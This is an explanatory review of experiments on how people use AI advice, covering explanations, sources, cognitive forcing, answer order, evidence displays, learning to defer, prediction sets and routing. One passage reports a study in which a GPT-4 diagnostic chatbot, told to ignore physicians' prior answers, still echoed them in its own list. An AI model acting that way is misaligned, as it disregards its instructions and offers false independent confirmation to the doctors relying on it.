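In their second study, Kim and colleagues tested ChatGPT's explanations on 308 people. Each person answered eight questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was right on half of them. The chatbot gave the answer alone or added an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The first two columns of figures in the table give people's accuracy. The other two combine those figures for a chatbot that is right 50% of the time, as in the experiment, and for one that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would respond to its answers in the same way.

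| Reply | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Overall, if right 50% of the time | Overall, if right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations again made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. On these figures, sources alone work best if the chatbot is right less than about 57% of the time, and sources with an explanation work best above that.

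Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though people who click may be more careful in general. The links were also real and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted the chatbot's wrong answers. A chatbot that cites irrelevant or misleading pages wouldn't offer this protection. Some of the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up right answers even after checking the AI's sources.

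Contradictions within an explanation can also help people notice an error. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the chatbot answered "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this. People still accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time with these explanations, compared with 83% with consistent ones, though the comparison rests on only three questions with contradictory explanations.

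*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) supports showing people the evidence itself. Participants checked AI-generated answers using the full source document, a few passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and about as accurately. They were also fast with the explanations, but they relied too much on the AI and were less accurate.

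Arguments on both sides may help when people can't check an answer at all. Palod and colleagues asked five groups of 25 high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer judged it correctly 53.8% of the time. Accuracy was 58.3% with an argument for the answer and 60.4% with arguments for and against it. Based on the published figures, people accepted about 58% of wrong answers after a one-sided argument and 47% after a two-sided one.

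The researchers conclude that only the two-sided arguments really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their data don't justify so firm a conclusion. People who saw the model's full intermediate reasoning also judged 60.4% of answers correctly, and with about 200 judgements per group, chance could produce differences of nearly ten points. Earlier, Bansal and colleagues found no significant gain from explaining the AI's second choice as well as its first.

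### Advice split by type of input

Many AI systems now combine several types of input, such as images and text. Showing a separate assessment for each type might help people notice when the combined advice is unreliable. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each price from the car's photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined advice. Half the participants also saw the two separate assessments, and half of each group saw written explanations.

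The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate assessments agreed. Agreement between them was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but people treated it as though it were:

| Separate assessments | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
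| Disagreed, hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing agreement made people accept more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong, while seeing disagreement had almost no effect. The response to agreement resembles correlation neglect, since both assessments came from the same model and could share its errors. But it wasn't unreasonable, because agreement may well be a good sign in other systems, and participants received no feedback to show them that it wasn't one here.

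Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Accuracy was 61.8% for people who saw only the combined advice and 66.9% for those who also saw the separate assessments and explanations. Both groups would have reached 75% by accepting all the advice.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict means for the reliability of the advice. This would help only if conflicts are more common when the advice is wrong, and designers would need to confirm that for their own system before presenting a conflict as a warning.

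## Changing when and how the advice appears

Designers can leave the advice itself alone and change when people see it, or what they have to do first. With an X-ray tool that puts the chance of an enlarged heart at 72%, the main options are:

- The tool shows 72% beside the image, and the radiologist answers once.
- She records her own reading, sees the 72% and can then revise.
- The tool shows its figure only if she clicks a button.
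- The figure appears after a delay, say 30 seconds.
- The tool gives no figure. It asks her about the outline of the heart, or lists the signs for and against enlargement.

The options other than showing the advice at once add friction, which makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking. This should lead the radiologist to accept wrong advice less often. But she can't tell in advance which advice is wrong, so she may also accept right advice less often.

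### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing is a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it on 199 online workers in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The workers looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap with an explanation and was right on 75% of the meals. On the rest, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested removing something else.

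Some workers saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click to see it, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The table shows how often workers picked the right ingredient to remove. The paper gives the figures for wrong advice and for all meals, which together imply approximate figures for right advice.

| | AI wrong | AI right (implied) | All meals |
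|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Advice with a forcing step | 27% | 67% | 57% |

The three forcing steps reduced the share of wrong suggestions that workers followed from 64% to 48%. These workers still did far worse on meals where the AI was wrong than workers without any AI. The three steps didn't differ significantly.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because workers also made less use of right advice. Friction raises accuracy only when

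share of wrong advice × gain when it is wrong > share of right advice × loss when it is right

Here the gain is 0.25 × 19 = 4.75 points and the loss is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 points, for a net gain of one point. If workers responded in the same way to a better AI, forcing would lower their accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the average differences were small. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without, and willingness to use the system often was 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, though workers found the forcing designs more complex. The main evidence for the trade-off is that workers who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. That correlation could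 also arise if trusting people accept more suggestions, whatever the design.

The researchers also split workers into two halves by how much they said they enjoy effortful thinking. They conclude that forcing mostly helped those who enjoy it. When the AI was wrong, this half went from 2% to 11% on the complete swap, while the other half went from 3% to about 6%, a rise that could be chance. But both halves got much better at picking the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, so the evidence for unequal benefits is fairly weak. The workers who enjoy thinking liked the forcing designs less than the non-forcing ones, while the other half rated both about the same.

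### Committing to an answer first

In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, most veterinary radiologists who gave a reading before seeing the tool's output kept that reading afterward. To find out whether this protected them from the tool's errors, the researchers looked at findings on which experts usually agree, because the correct answer is most certain there. When the tool was right, radiologists who saw its output from the start were right 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When the tool was wrong, the two groups were right 62% and 66% of the time, respectively.

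On these figures, answering first gains four points when the advice is wrong and loses two when it is right, so it helps overall only if the tool is wrong more than a third of the time. Across all findings, the tool was wrong 6% of the time. With only 19 radiologists, though, the differences may be due to chance.

There is better evidence that seeing advice early pulled people towards it. The tool marked a finding with a red triangle when its confidence passed 60%. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below that limit and 48% of those just above it. For radiologists who answered first, the increase was only from 25% to 40%. The tool's confidence was nearly the same on both sides of the limit, so the triangle itself probably had a large effect. The timing mattered less for findings that need immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of the flagged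 ones when they saw the flags from the start and 65% when they answered first.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the advice took about 190 seconds per image, as did those who had it from the start. But they found the tool useful on only 17% of images, compared with 36% for the other group. They also wanted a colleague's opinion less often when they saw a critical finding that the tool hadn't flagged (9% of the time, compared with 22%). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that late advice is easy to dismiss because reopening a finished case takes effort.

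A chatbot trial also found no overall advantage in having the doctor answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026, first released in 2025), gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians worked with ordinary reference sources, pasted their answers into the chat and could then revise them. The system could set out where the two assessments agreed and disagreed, and criticise both.

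| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a gap of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, and chance is a less likely explanation (p = 0.026). The 75% comes from the first answers of physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice, so their seven-point gain includes any benefit of considering the case a second time.

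Having the physician go first had another drawback, because the chatbot received the physician's answers before giving its own. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to ignore them. Yet in a sample of cases, its list contained all three of the physician's first diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. A physician might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. The software could avoid the problem by generating the AI's assessment before giving it the physician's.

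Other evidence on order is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made slightly better predictions when they answered before seeing the advice. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues, in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than teams that handed cases from one to the other. Handing over a case isn't quite the same as answering first, so this is only indirect evidence for showing the advice early.

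In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, a trial on kidney disease, doctors gave an answer before seeing the AI's and rarely abandoned it afterward if it was correct. Doctors with AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors without it. GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time, so the doctors with AI left much good advice unused.

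### Questions and evidence in place of a recommendation

A system can also withhold its answer and turn its explanation into a question. The X-ray tool could ask the radiologist how the width of the heart compares with that of the chest, instead of reporting that the heart's outline is too wide. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't just tell me, ask me*, found that people judged logic more accurately with such questions than with causal explanations. A question can help only someone who is able to work out the answer.

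Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that systems give evidence for and against each option and leave the choice to the person. He compares a friend who announces an answer and defends it with one who asks what you are planning and points out the plan's strengths and weaknesses. In Miller's view, cognitive forcing only delays the first friend's answer, because the system still recommends an option and justifies it.

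Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin cancer. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the bleeding and the position on the back as evidence in favour, and the itching and a recent colour change as evidence against. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who made the best decisions settled on a diagnosis quickly and then looked for evidence against it. Systems that recommend an answer rarely supply evidence against it.

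Miller acknowledges that the design probably takes more effort than reading a recommendation, and that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too. He intends it for important decisions that come up rarely and leave time to think. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) mentions that some intensive-care and emergency doctors preferred a synthesis of information to a risk score that might challenge their authority, but the study that found this didn't test their decisions. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes a related design by Ma and colleagues that shows people only the evidence against the answer they prefer.

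Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal with 302 people who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The evidence came from six features of each house, such as its age and location. Each feature's weight was its log-likelihood ratio, the same measure Kong and colleagues use for cues.

One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The last group saw the evidence about all three price bands, also without a prediction. The AI was wrong on six of the 12 houses.

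| Display | Matched wrong predictions | Differed from right predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for every option | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between people's stated confidence and the actual outcome, so lower is better. People with evidence for every option scored best and took no longer than the others. Evidence about one unnamed option was much less useful, since people had to guess which option it concerned. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, had found that an explanation without a recommendation helped people decide, but did not establish how well this design would work when the AI made errors.

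Whether showing evidence for every option helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with the recommendation, this display lowered acceptance of wrong predictions by about 21 points and of right ones by about 7. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction had chosen the right price band instead, the display would improve accuracy only when the AI is right less than 76% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall by about four points.

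Hiding the prediction also didn't remove its influence. The three price bands were equally common in the data, so the AI always predicted the band with the most evidence in its favour, and anyone who added up the evidence could work out the prediction. In a smaller follow-up, where people explained their choices in writing, the evidence for one expensive house pointed to "medium", and everyone who saw the evidence for all three bands chose it.

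In a newer experiment, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation, but accuracy didn't differ significantly.

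Benk and Miller argue that accuracy hides a change in how much evidence people require before they answer "present". They measure this threshold as

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve that corresponds to each rate. Someone who spots 60% of the themes and wrongly reports 10% of the absent ones has a threshold of 0.51. Someone who spots 90% and wrongly reports 40% has a threshold of −0.51. If half the themes are present, both are right 75% of the time, but they make different mistakes.

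Compared with no AI, recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 on their own and by 0.34 with explanations. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which wasn't statistically significant. Benk and Miller treat the lower threshold as a bias, which makes sense in their example of a forensic analyst who might accuse an innocent person. But participants started out very cautious, with a baseline of 1.16, so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. In cancer screening, where a miss can be worse than a false alarm, the same shift might be welcome. The gap between a plain recommendation and evidence alone is small, given the uncertainty of about 0.06 in each estimate.

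In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) suggest building Miller's proposal on formal models of argument, so that several AI systems could debate the options. They present this as a long-term research agenda.

### Where to put the friction

Comparisons of friction's effects on right and wrong advice in the meal, X-ray and house-price experiments suggest that friction does more harm than good when the AI's accuracy is above about 79%, 67% and 76%, respectively. These are rough figures from three quite different tasks, but many current systems are more accurate than that on the tasks people give them. For such systems, adding the same friction to every case would probably make people's decisions less accurate. Experiments with many planted errors make friction look more helpful than it would be in ordinary use.

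Friction can still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are much more harmful than the ones it causes. If the X-ray tool is right 94% of the time, the radiologists' figures imply that answering first would prevent 24 mistakes per 10,000 findings and cause 188. The prevented mistakes would have to be about eight times as harmful, on average, as the ones caused for the harms to balance.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only on cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Based on their meal results, forcing would add 0.4 × 19 − 0.6 × 5 = 4.6 points on cases where the AI is right 60% of the time, but subtract 3.8 points on cases where it is right 95% of the time. To separate these cases, the system needs a confidence figure that is reliably lower when the AI is more likely to be wrong.

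Designers can also add friction to rejecting advice. Fogliato and colleagues propose that radiologists write down their reasons or get a second opinion when they disagree with a confident tool about a critical finding, but they didn't test this. Such friction would suit a tool that is more accurate than its users, because most disagreements would then be the user's mistakes. The child-welfare hotline adds such friction by requiring a supervisor to approve some overrides.

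## Deciding which cases go to the person and which to the machine

The designs described so far leave every case with the person and try to improve how she uses the advice. An organisation can instead divide the cases, so that the AI decides some alone and a person decides the rest alone. Nobody then has to judge whether to follow the AI's advice. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that this would have suited most of the X-rays in their study. The hard part is predicting, before anyone has read an X-ray, whether the person or the AI is more likely to read it correctly.

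Suppose a wrong reading costs a veterinary practice $100 and a radiologist's time costs $5 per image. If the tool answers, the expected cost is its chance of error times $100. If the radiologist answers, it is her chance of error times $100, plus $5. The total is lowest when each image goes wherever its own expected cost is lower, so the tool should pass an image on when

radiologist's chance of error × $100 + $5 < tool's chance of error × $100

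The table applies this rule to 100 invented images of four kinds.

| Kind of image | Images | Tool wrong | Radiologist wrong | Cost per image, tool | Cost per image, radiologist | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70 | 2% | 4% | $2 | $9 | Tool |
| Unusual breed | 10 | 30% | 10% | $30 | $15 | Radiologist |
| Blurred | 10 | 30% | 40% | $30 | $45 | Tool |
| Borderline heart size | 10 | 12% | 9% | $12 | $14 | Tool |

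With this division, the practice can expect 6.6 errors, compared with 8.6 if the tool reads everything and 8.7 if the radiologist does. The total cost is $710, against $860 for the tool alone and $1,370 for the radiologist alone. She judges borderline hearts slightly better than the tool does, but the difference is too small to justify the cost of her time.

A simpler rule would send the radiologist every image the tool is unsure about. Here that means the blurred images as well as those of unusual breeds, and the radiologist is even worse than the tool at reading blurred images. The total cost rises to $860, the same as using the tool for every image.

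### Learning to defer

Programs that decline to answer when they are unsure date back to work on character recognition in the 1950s. Their designers usually set a fixed penalty for declining, regardless of who handled the case next. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the next decision-maker's expected error on that case, and called this learning to defer. In their example, a program that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment should still answer if the doctor is even worse at detecting them.

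For each case, their program produces a prediction and a probability *π* of passing the case on. Training adjusts both to minimise

(1 − π) × program's loss + π × person's loss

where a loss is a score for how wrong an answer is. If the person's loss is the same on every case, this is the older method again.

One of their tests used records of criminal defendants and a simulated decision-maker that had a fact about each defendant that the program lacked. To make the decision-maker unreliable, the researchers reversed 30% of its predictions for younger defendants, which left it less accurate overall than the program. The best combinations of the two still beat either one alone. The program had learned to send the decision-maker more of the older defendants, whom it judged well, and fewer of the younger ones.

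Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, made the training simpler by treating "pass" as one more possible answer. The training data consist of cases, their right answers and the expert's answers. For each case, the program divides a total of 100% among "enlarged", "normal" and "pass", and training minimises

loss = −log(share for the right answer) − log(share for "pass")

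The last term counts only when the expert was right. Training therefore always rewards the program for answering correctly, and also for handing the expert cases that the expert gets right.

Suppose a group of X-rays look alike to the program. The heart is enlarged in 70% of them, and the radiologist reads 80% of them correctly. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the loss is lowest when the shares for "enlarged", "normal" and "pass" are in the proportions 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.8, or 39%, 17% and 44%. "Pass" has the largest share, so the radiologist gets these images. If she read only 60% of them correctly, "enlarged" would have the largest share and the program would answer. With enough data and a flexible enough program, this method arrives at the basic rule with no charge for the expert's time, and the researchers note that one is easy to add.

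Training a limited program to classify cases and to decide which go to the expert at the same time also lets it concentrate on what the expert does badly. In one test, a simulated expert was perfect on five of ten kinds of picture and guessed on the others. With only 2,000 training pictures, the joint method reached 70.1% accuracy. Training separate models to classify the pictures and to predict the expert's success, then using whichever was more confident, gave 62.3%.

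Mozannar and Sontag also used real human answers, from a collection in which about 50 online workers had labelled each picture. The program answered 52% of the pictures itself and was right on 99.2% of those. The rest went to a simulated average worker, whose answers the researchers drew from the recorded ones. Together they were right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the average worker alone. The gain in accuracy is small, but the worker would have had about half as many pictures to label. The test can't show how people would perform if they received only the difficult half.

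The method depends on data about human errors, which few organisations have. The veterinary practice would need the radiologist's unaided readings of many images and the true diagnoses. If the expert has labelled only some of the cases, a second model can learn from those and estimate where she would go wrong on the others, as Mozannar and Sontag did with the workers. The problem is worse for bail decisions, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have returned to court.

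The data can also go out of date. Once the system is running, the radiologist no longer reads the images that the tool keeps, so the practice wouldn't notice if she became better than the tool at some of them. Sending her a small random sample of those images would reveal this, but reading them would use up some of the time saved.

Routing cases for accuracy can also spread errors less fairly across groups. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, a program that looked for hateful or offensive tweets could pass tweets to a simulated expert. The gap in false-alarm rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets was 0.23 for the program alone and 0.03 for the expert, but 0.45 when the more confident of the two decided. An organisation therefore has to check the combined system for bias, even if it has already checked the person and the machine separately.

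### A short list in place of one answer

The person and the AI can also divide the work within each case. The AI rules out most of the possible answers, and the person chooses among the rest. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed this with simulated experts. The short list, called a prediction set, is built to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, say 90%.

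To build such lists for photographs, a designer first runs a classifier on 99 pictures whose right answers are known. The classifier gives every possible answer a score between 0 and 1. The designer takes the right answer's score for each picture and sets the cut-off at the 90th-highest of these 99 scores. If the cut-off is 0.15, the list for a new picture contains every answer that scores at least 0.15. For a clear picture, the classifier might score "dog" at 0.95, and the list would contain only that answer. For a noisy picture, it might score "dog" at 0.50, "cat" at 0.30 and "bear" at 0.17, so all three would go on the list. If the new pictures resemble the 99, the list will contain the right answer about 90% of the time on average, though not necessarily for every kind of picture.

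If people have to choose from the list, their accuracy is

chance that the right answer is on the list × chance that they pick it when it is

Shorter lists make the choice easier but leave out the right answer more often.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this on 2,751 online workers, who sorted noisy pictures into 16 categories. The workers alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone 84.8%. If the lists people chose from contained the right answer 95% of the time, they would have to pick it in 80% of those cases to match their unaided accuracy, and in 89% to match the classifier.

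One version of the test made people choose from the list, and another let them select "Other" and give any answer. People were more accurate when they had to choose from the list, at every competitive list setting, even though "Other" let them answer correctly when the list was wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) also reports that people who could select "Other" found a right answer missing from the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was listed. Some of those mistakes would have happened with a compulsory list too, so the direct comparison of accuracy is stronger evidence.

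The best list length depends on the people, so designers have to find it by experiment. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez speed this up by assuming that someone who picks the right answer from a long list would also have picked it from a shorter list that still contained it. Each response then provides information about many list lengths. They can't test the assumption for an individual, but on average people did better with shorter lists, except on very easy pictures.

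A compulsory list stops people from overruling a good adviser. This does little harm when online workers are sorting pictures, but a radiologist who sees a condition that isn't on the list would have to record a diagnosis she believes is false. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare their system to flight controls that prevent pilots from taking certain actions, but they acknowledge that it still needs testing with experts such as doctors.

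The approach also works when decisions follow one another. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a spreading wildfire. An AI scored each burning square, and players could act only on squares that scored close to the best one. Players restricted in this way did about 30% better than people playing alone and a little over 2% better than the AI alone. This is a case of complementarity even though the AI was much better than unaided players and might have been expected to do best by itself.

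### Merging two confidences

The noisy pictures came from an earlier study by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity* (2022). In that study, the person and the classifier both answer every case instead of dividing the cases between them, and a statistical model combines their answers and confidence.

Suppose a person thinks a picture shows a cat (50%), a dog (45%) or a bear (5%), and a classifier gives a bear 50%, a dog 45% and a cat 5%. If the three animals are equally common and the two judgements rest on separate evidence, their probabilities can be combined by multiplying them. "Dog" gets 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, while "cat" and "bear" each get 0.025. The merged answer is "dog", with a probability of 80%, although neither the person nor the classifier would have chosen it. With only two possible answers, the same calculation always gives the answer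 that was held with more confidence.

People rarely give a probability for every option, so Steyvers and colleagues built a model that uses the person's answer, a confidence rating and a record of typical mistakes. If someone often mistakes dogs for cats, their answer "cat" is also some evidence for "dog". The researchers found that a pair's combined answers can be more accurate than either member's alone, even when one member is clearly more accurate, if the gap isn't too large. The more closely the two members' confidence is related, the smaller the gap has to be. Including people's confidence ratings improved the results.

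Software that merges the person's judgment with the machine's can allow for overlap in the evidence behind them, which people tend to neglect. But merging saves no labour, since the person still has to judge every case.

### Routing across many kinds of question

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on much more varied tasks, including long texts, factual searches, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and detecting deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The 420 participants were online workers without special expertise. They could use the internet and other AI tools but were told not to rely on AI alone.

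After excluding one set of questions that the AI almost always answered correctly, the researchers had 1,586 items for the routing analysis. They used 634 of these to calibrate the workers' and the AI's confidence and choose cut-offs, and tested the routing rules on the other 952. One rule used the human answer only if the workers' confidence was above one cut-off and the AI's was below another.

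| Who answered the 952 test items | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 49.9% |
| AI alone | 68.9% |
| Best routed combination | 69.3% |

A gain of 0.4 points is about four questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result can't show whether routing helped, though it suggests that any benefit was slight.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Sending exactly those items to people would have raised accuracy to about 78%, but the actual rules captured less than a twentieth of that gain. The main obstacle was identifying those items. On the 122 test items chosen for low AI confidence, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the workers' majority vote was right 35.2% of the time. These questions were hard for people too, and passing them all to people would have lowered accuracy. On the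 deception items, the AI's confidence was practically unrelated to whether it was right.

The type of question may be a better guide. In the factual searches, people beat the AI on 12 questions, all of which could be answered with a single search. The AI did better when a question required several linked facts. A routing rule could be based on the number of steps a question needs, but the researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the results and would have to test it on new questions.

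These figures would probably differ with a stronger AI, or with trained specialists, who might know more of what the AI doesn't.

### Helping people with the hardest questions

If people are no better than the AI on the questions where its confidence is lowest, a designer can try to help them with those questions. One of the two ways Xu and colleagues tested was to show workers the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This resembles a prediction set that always contains two answers, except that workers could also give a different one.

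Individual workers' accuracy on the low-confidence items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. With majority votes, the rise was only from 35.2% to 38.5%. Most of the individual gain came from questions that the AI had answered correctly:

| Low-confidence items | Workers alone | Workers with two AI answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points |
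| AI wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points |

The gain on questions that the AI got wrong could be due to chance (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing the answers made people rely on the AI too much, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI's main answer was wrong, workers adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, but they were no less accurate on those questions than workers without help. The aid seems to have failed to help people correct the AI, rather than misled them. Workers also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when it was right.

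The other aid split each question into about nine parts on average. The AI answered the parts it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the AI assembled the final answer. Accuracy was 26.3%, slightly lower than without help, but results varied widely between tasks. On 20 factual searches, the majority-vote score rose from 45% to 55%, probably because a person could look up each part. On 12 graduate science questions, it fell from 50% to 8%. Those questions required people to consider several technical constraints together, and some of the AI's confident answers were wrong.

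On 16 questions about long texts, splitting the task into parts raised the score from 37.5% to 62.5%. The AI alone also scored 62.5%, and people received hardly any of the parts, so the gain doesn't show that involving people helped. The method failed on deception detection because the AI divided up the topic of each conversation instead of focusing on whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

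Neither aid raised the accuracy of the whole routed system above 69.3%. The low-confidence questions were a small share of the total. Workers who saw the AI's two answers were only about as accurate as the AI on these questions, and workers who received split questions were less accurate than the AI.

### Training the adviser for its user

Developers usually train an AI to be as accurate as possible by itself, then give it to a person who may or may not follow its advice. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) propose training it for how well the person and the AI do together. The person still makes every decision, but the system chooses which of two models advises on each case.

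Their proposal rests on a simple model of behaviour in which a person keeps her own answer whenever she is confident. When she is unsure, she follows the AI with a probability equal to the share of her confident cases on which the AI agrees with her. If the AI contradicts her on 20% of her confident cases, for example, she follows it on 80% of the cases where she is unsure. In this model, correcting her when she is confident doesn't change her answer, and it lowers her trust in the AI, so she follows it less often when she is unsure.

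A single model can't always both agree with people when they are confident and be right when they are unsure, so the researchers train two. One learns to reproduce people's answers on the cases where they are confident. The other learns the right answers, with most weight on the cases where people are unsure. The system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident.

The test used pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. The researchers simulated people's decisions based on data from a pilot study of 500 pictures. The simulated people were right 65.1% of the time when working alone.

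| AI adviser | AI alone | Simulated person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree with the person | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to correct errors | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the pair | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Switching gave the simulated pair its best result, but the pair was still 7.5 percentage points less accurate than the switching system would have been without the person (82.6%). Part of the improvement over the other advisers may simply reflect the switching system's much higher accuracy, so a fairer comparison would use a single model with the same accuracy.

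The behaviour model is also doubtful. In the face experiment by Kovach and colleagues, people who were almost certain changed their beliefs a great deal when an AI contradicted them, but in the model such people never do. If people will listen when they are confident and wrong, an adviser trained to agree with them misses the errors they are least likely to find themselves. A live experiment would have to test whether the extra trust is worth those missed corrections.

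### When people choose what to delegate

A person can also decide in advance when to let the AI act. In the trivia tournament, Gor and colleagues studied this choice with questions read aloud as a series of clues, from hard to easy. Any player, including the two AI systems on each team, could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned ten points. A wrong interruption lost the team five points and barred the whole team from answering that question. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game, but they had to decide before knowing what it would answer.

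Teams sometimes muted an AI after a single bad mistake. One AI interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was "Christ", and its team immediately asked to mute it. In general, an AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it. Teams also muted AIs more often on subjects where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning.

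Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have with the AIs always active. Gor and colleagues estimate that the teams obtained 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every question and every AI answer in advance. The figure is approximate because nobody can know whether a human teammate would have answered correctly if the AI had been muted.

When teams muted an AI, they did so at the best moment only 9% of the time and too late 73% of the time. Gor and colleagues interpret the late mutings as overreliance, but some delay is unavoidable. A team can't tell that an AI is unreliable until it has made mistakes, and muting it after one error would sometimes remove a good player. The 18% of mutings that came too early missed the best moment by more than the late ones did, almost ten questions on average in a game of twenty.

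The same teams were good at using AI answers they could inspect. On questions where they saw the AIs' suggestions before deciding, they were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their own first answers and 59.4% for an AI picked at random. Even someone who always knew which of the two AIs to follow would have reached only 77.6%. A team that reads an answer and its explanation gets information about that question, whereas a team deciding whether to mute an AI relies on the AI's general record.

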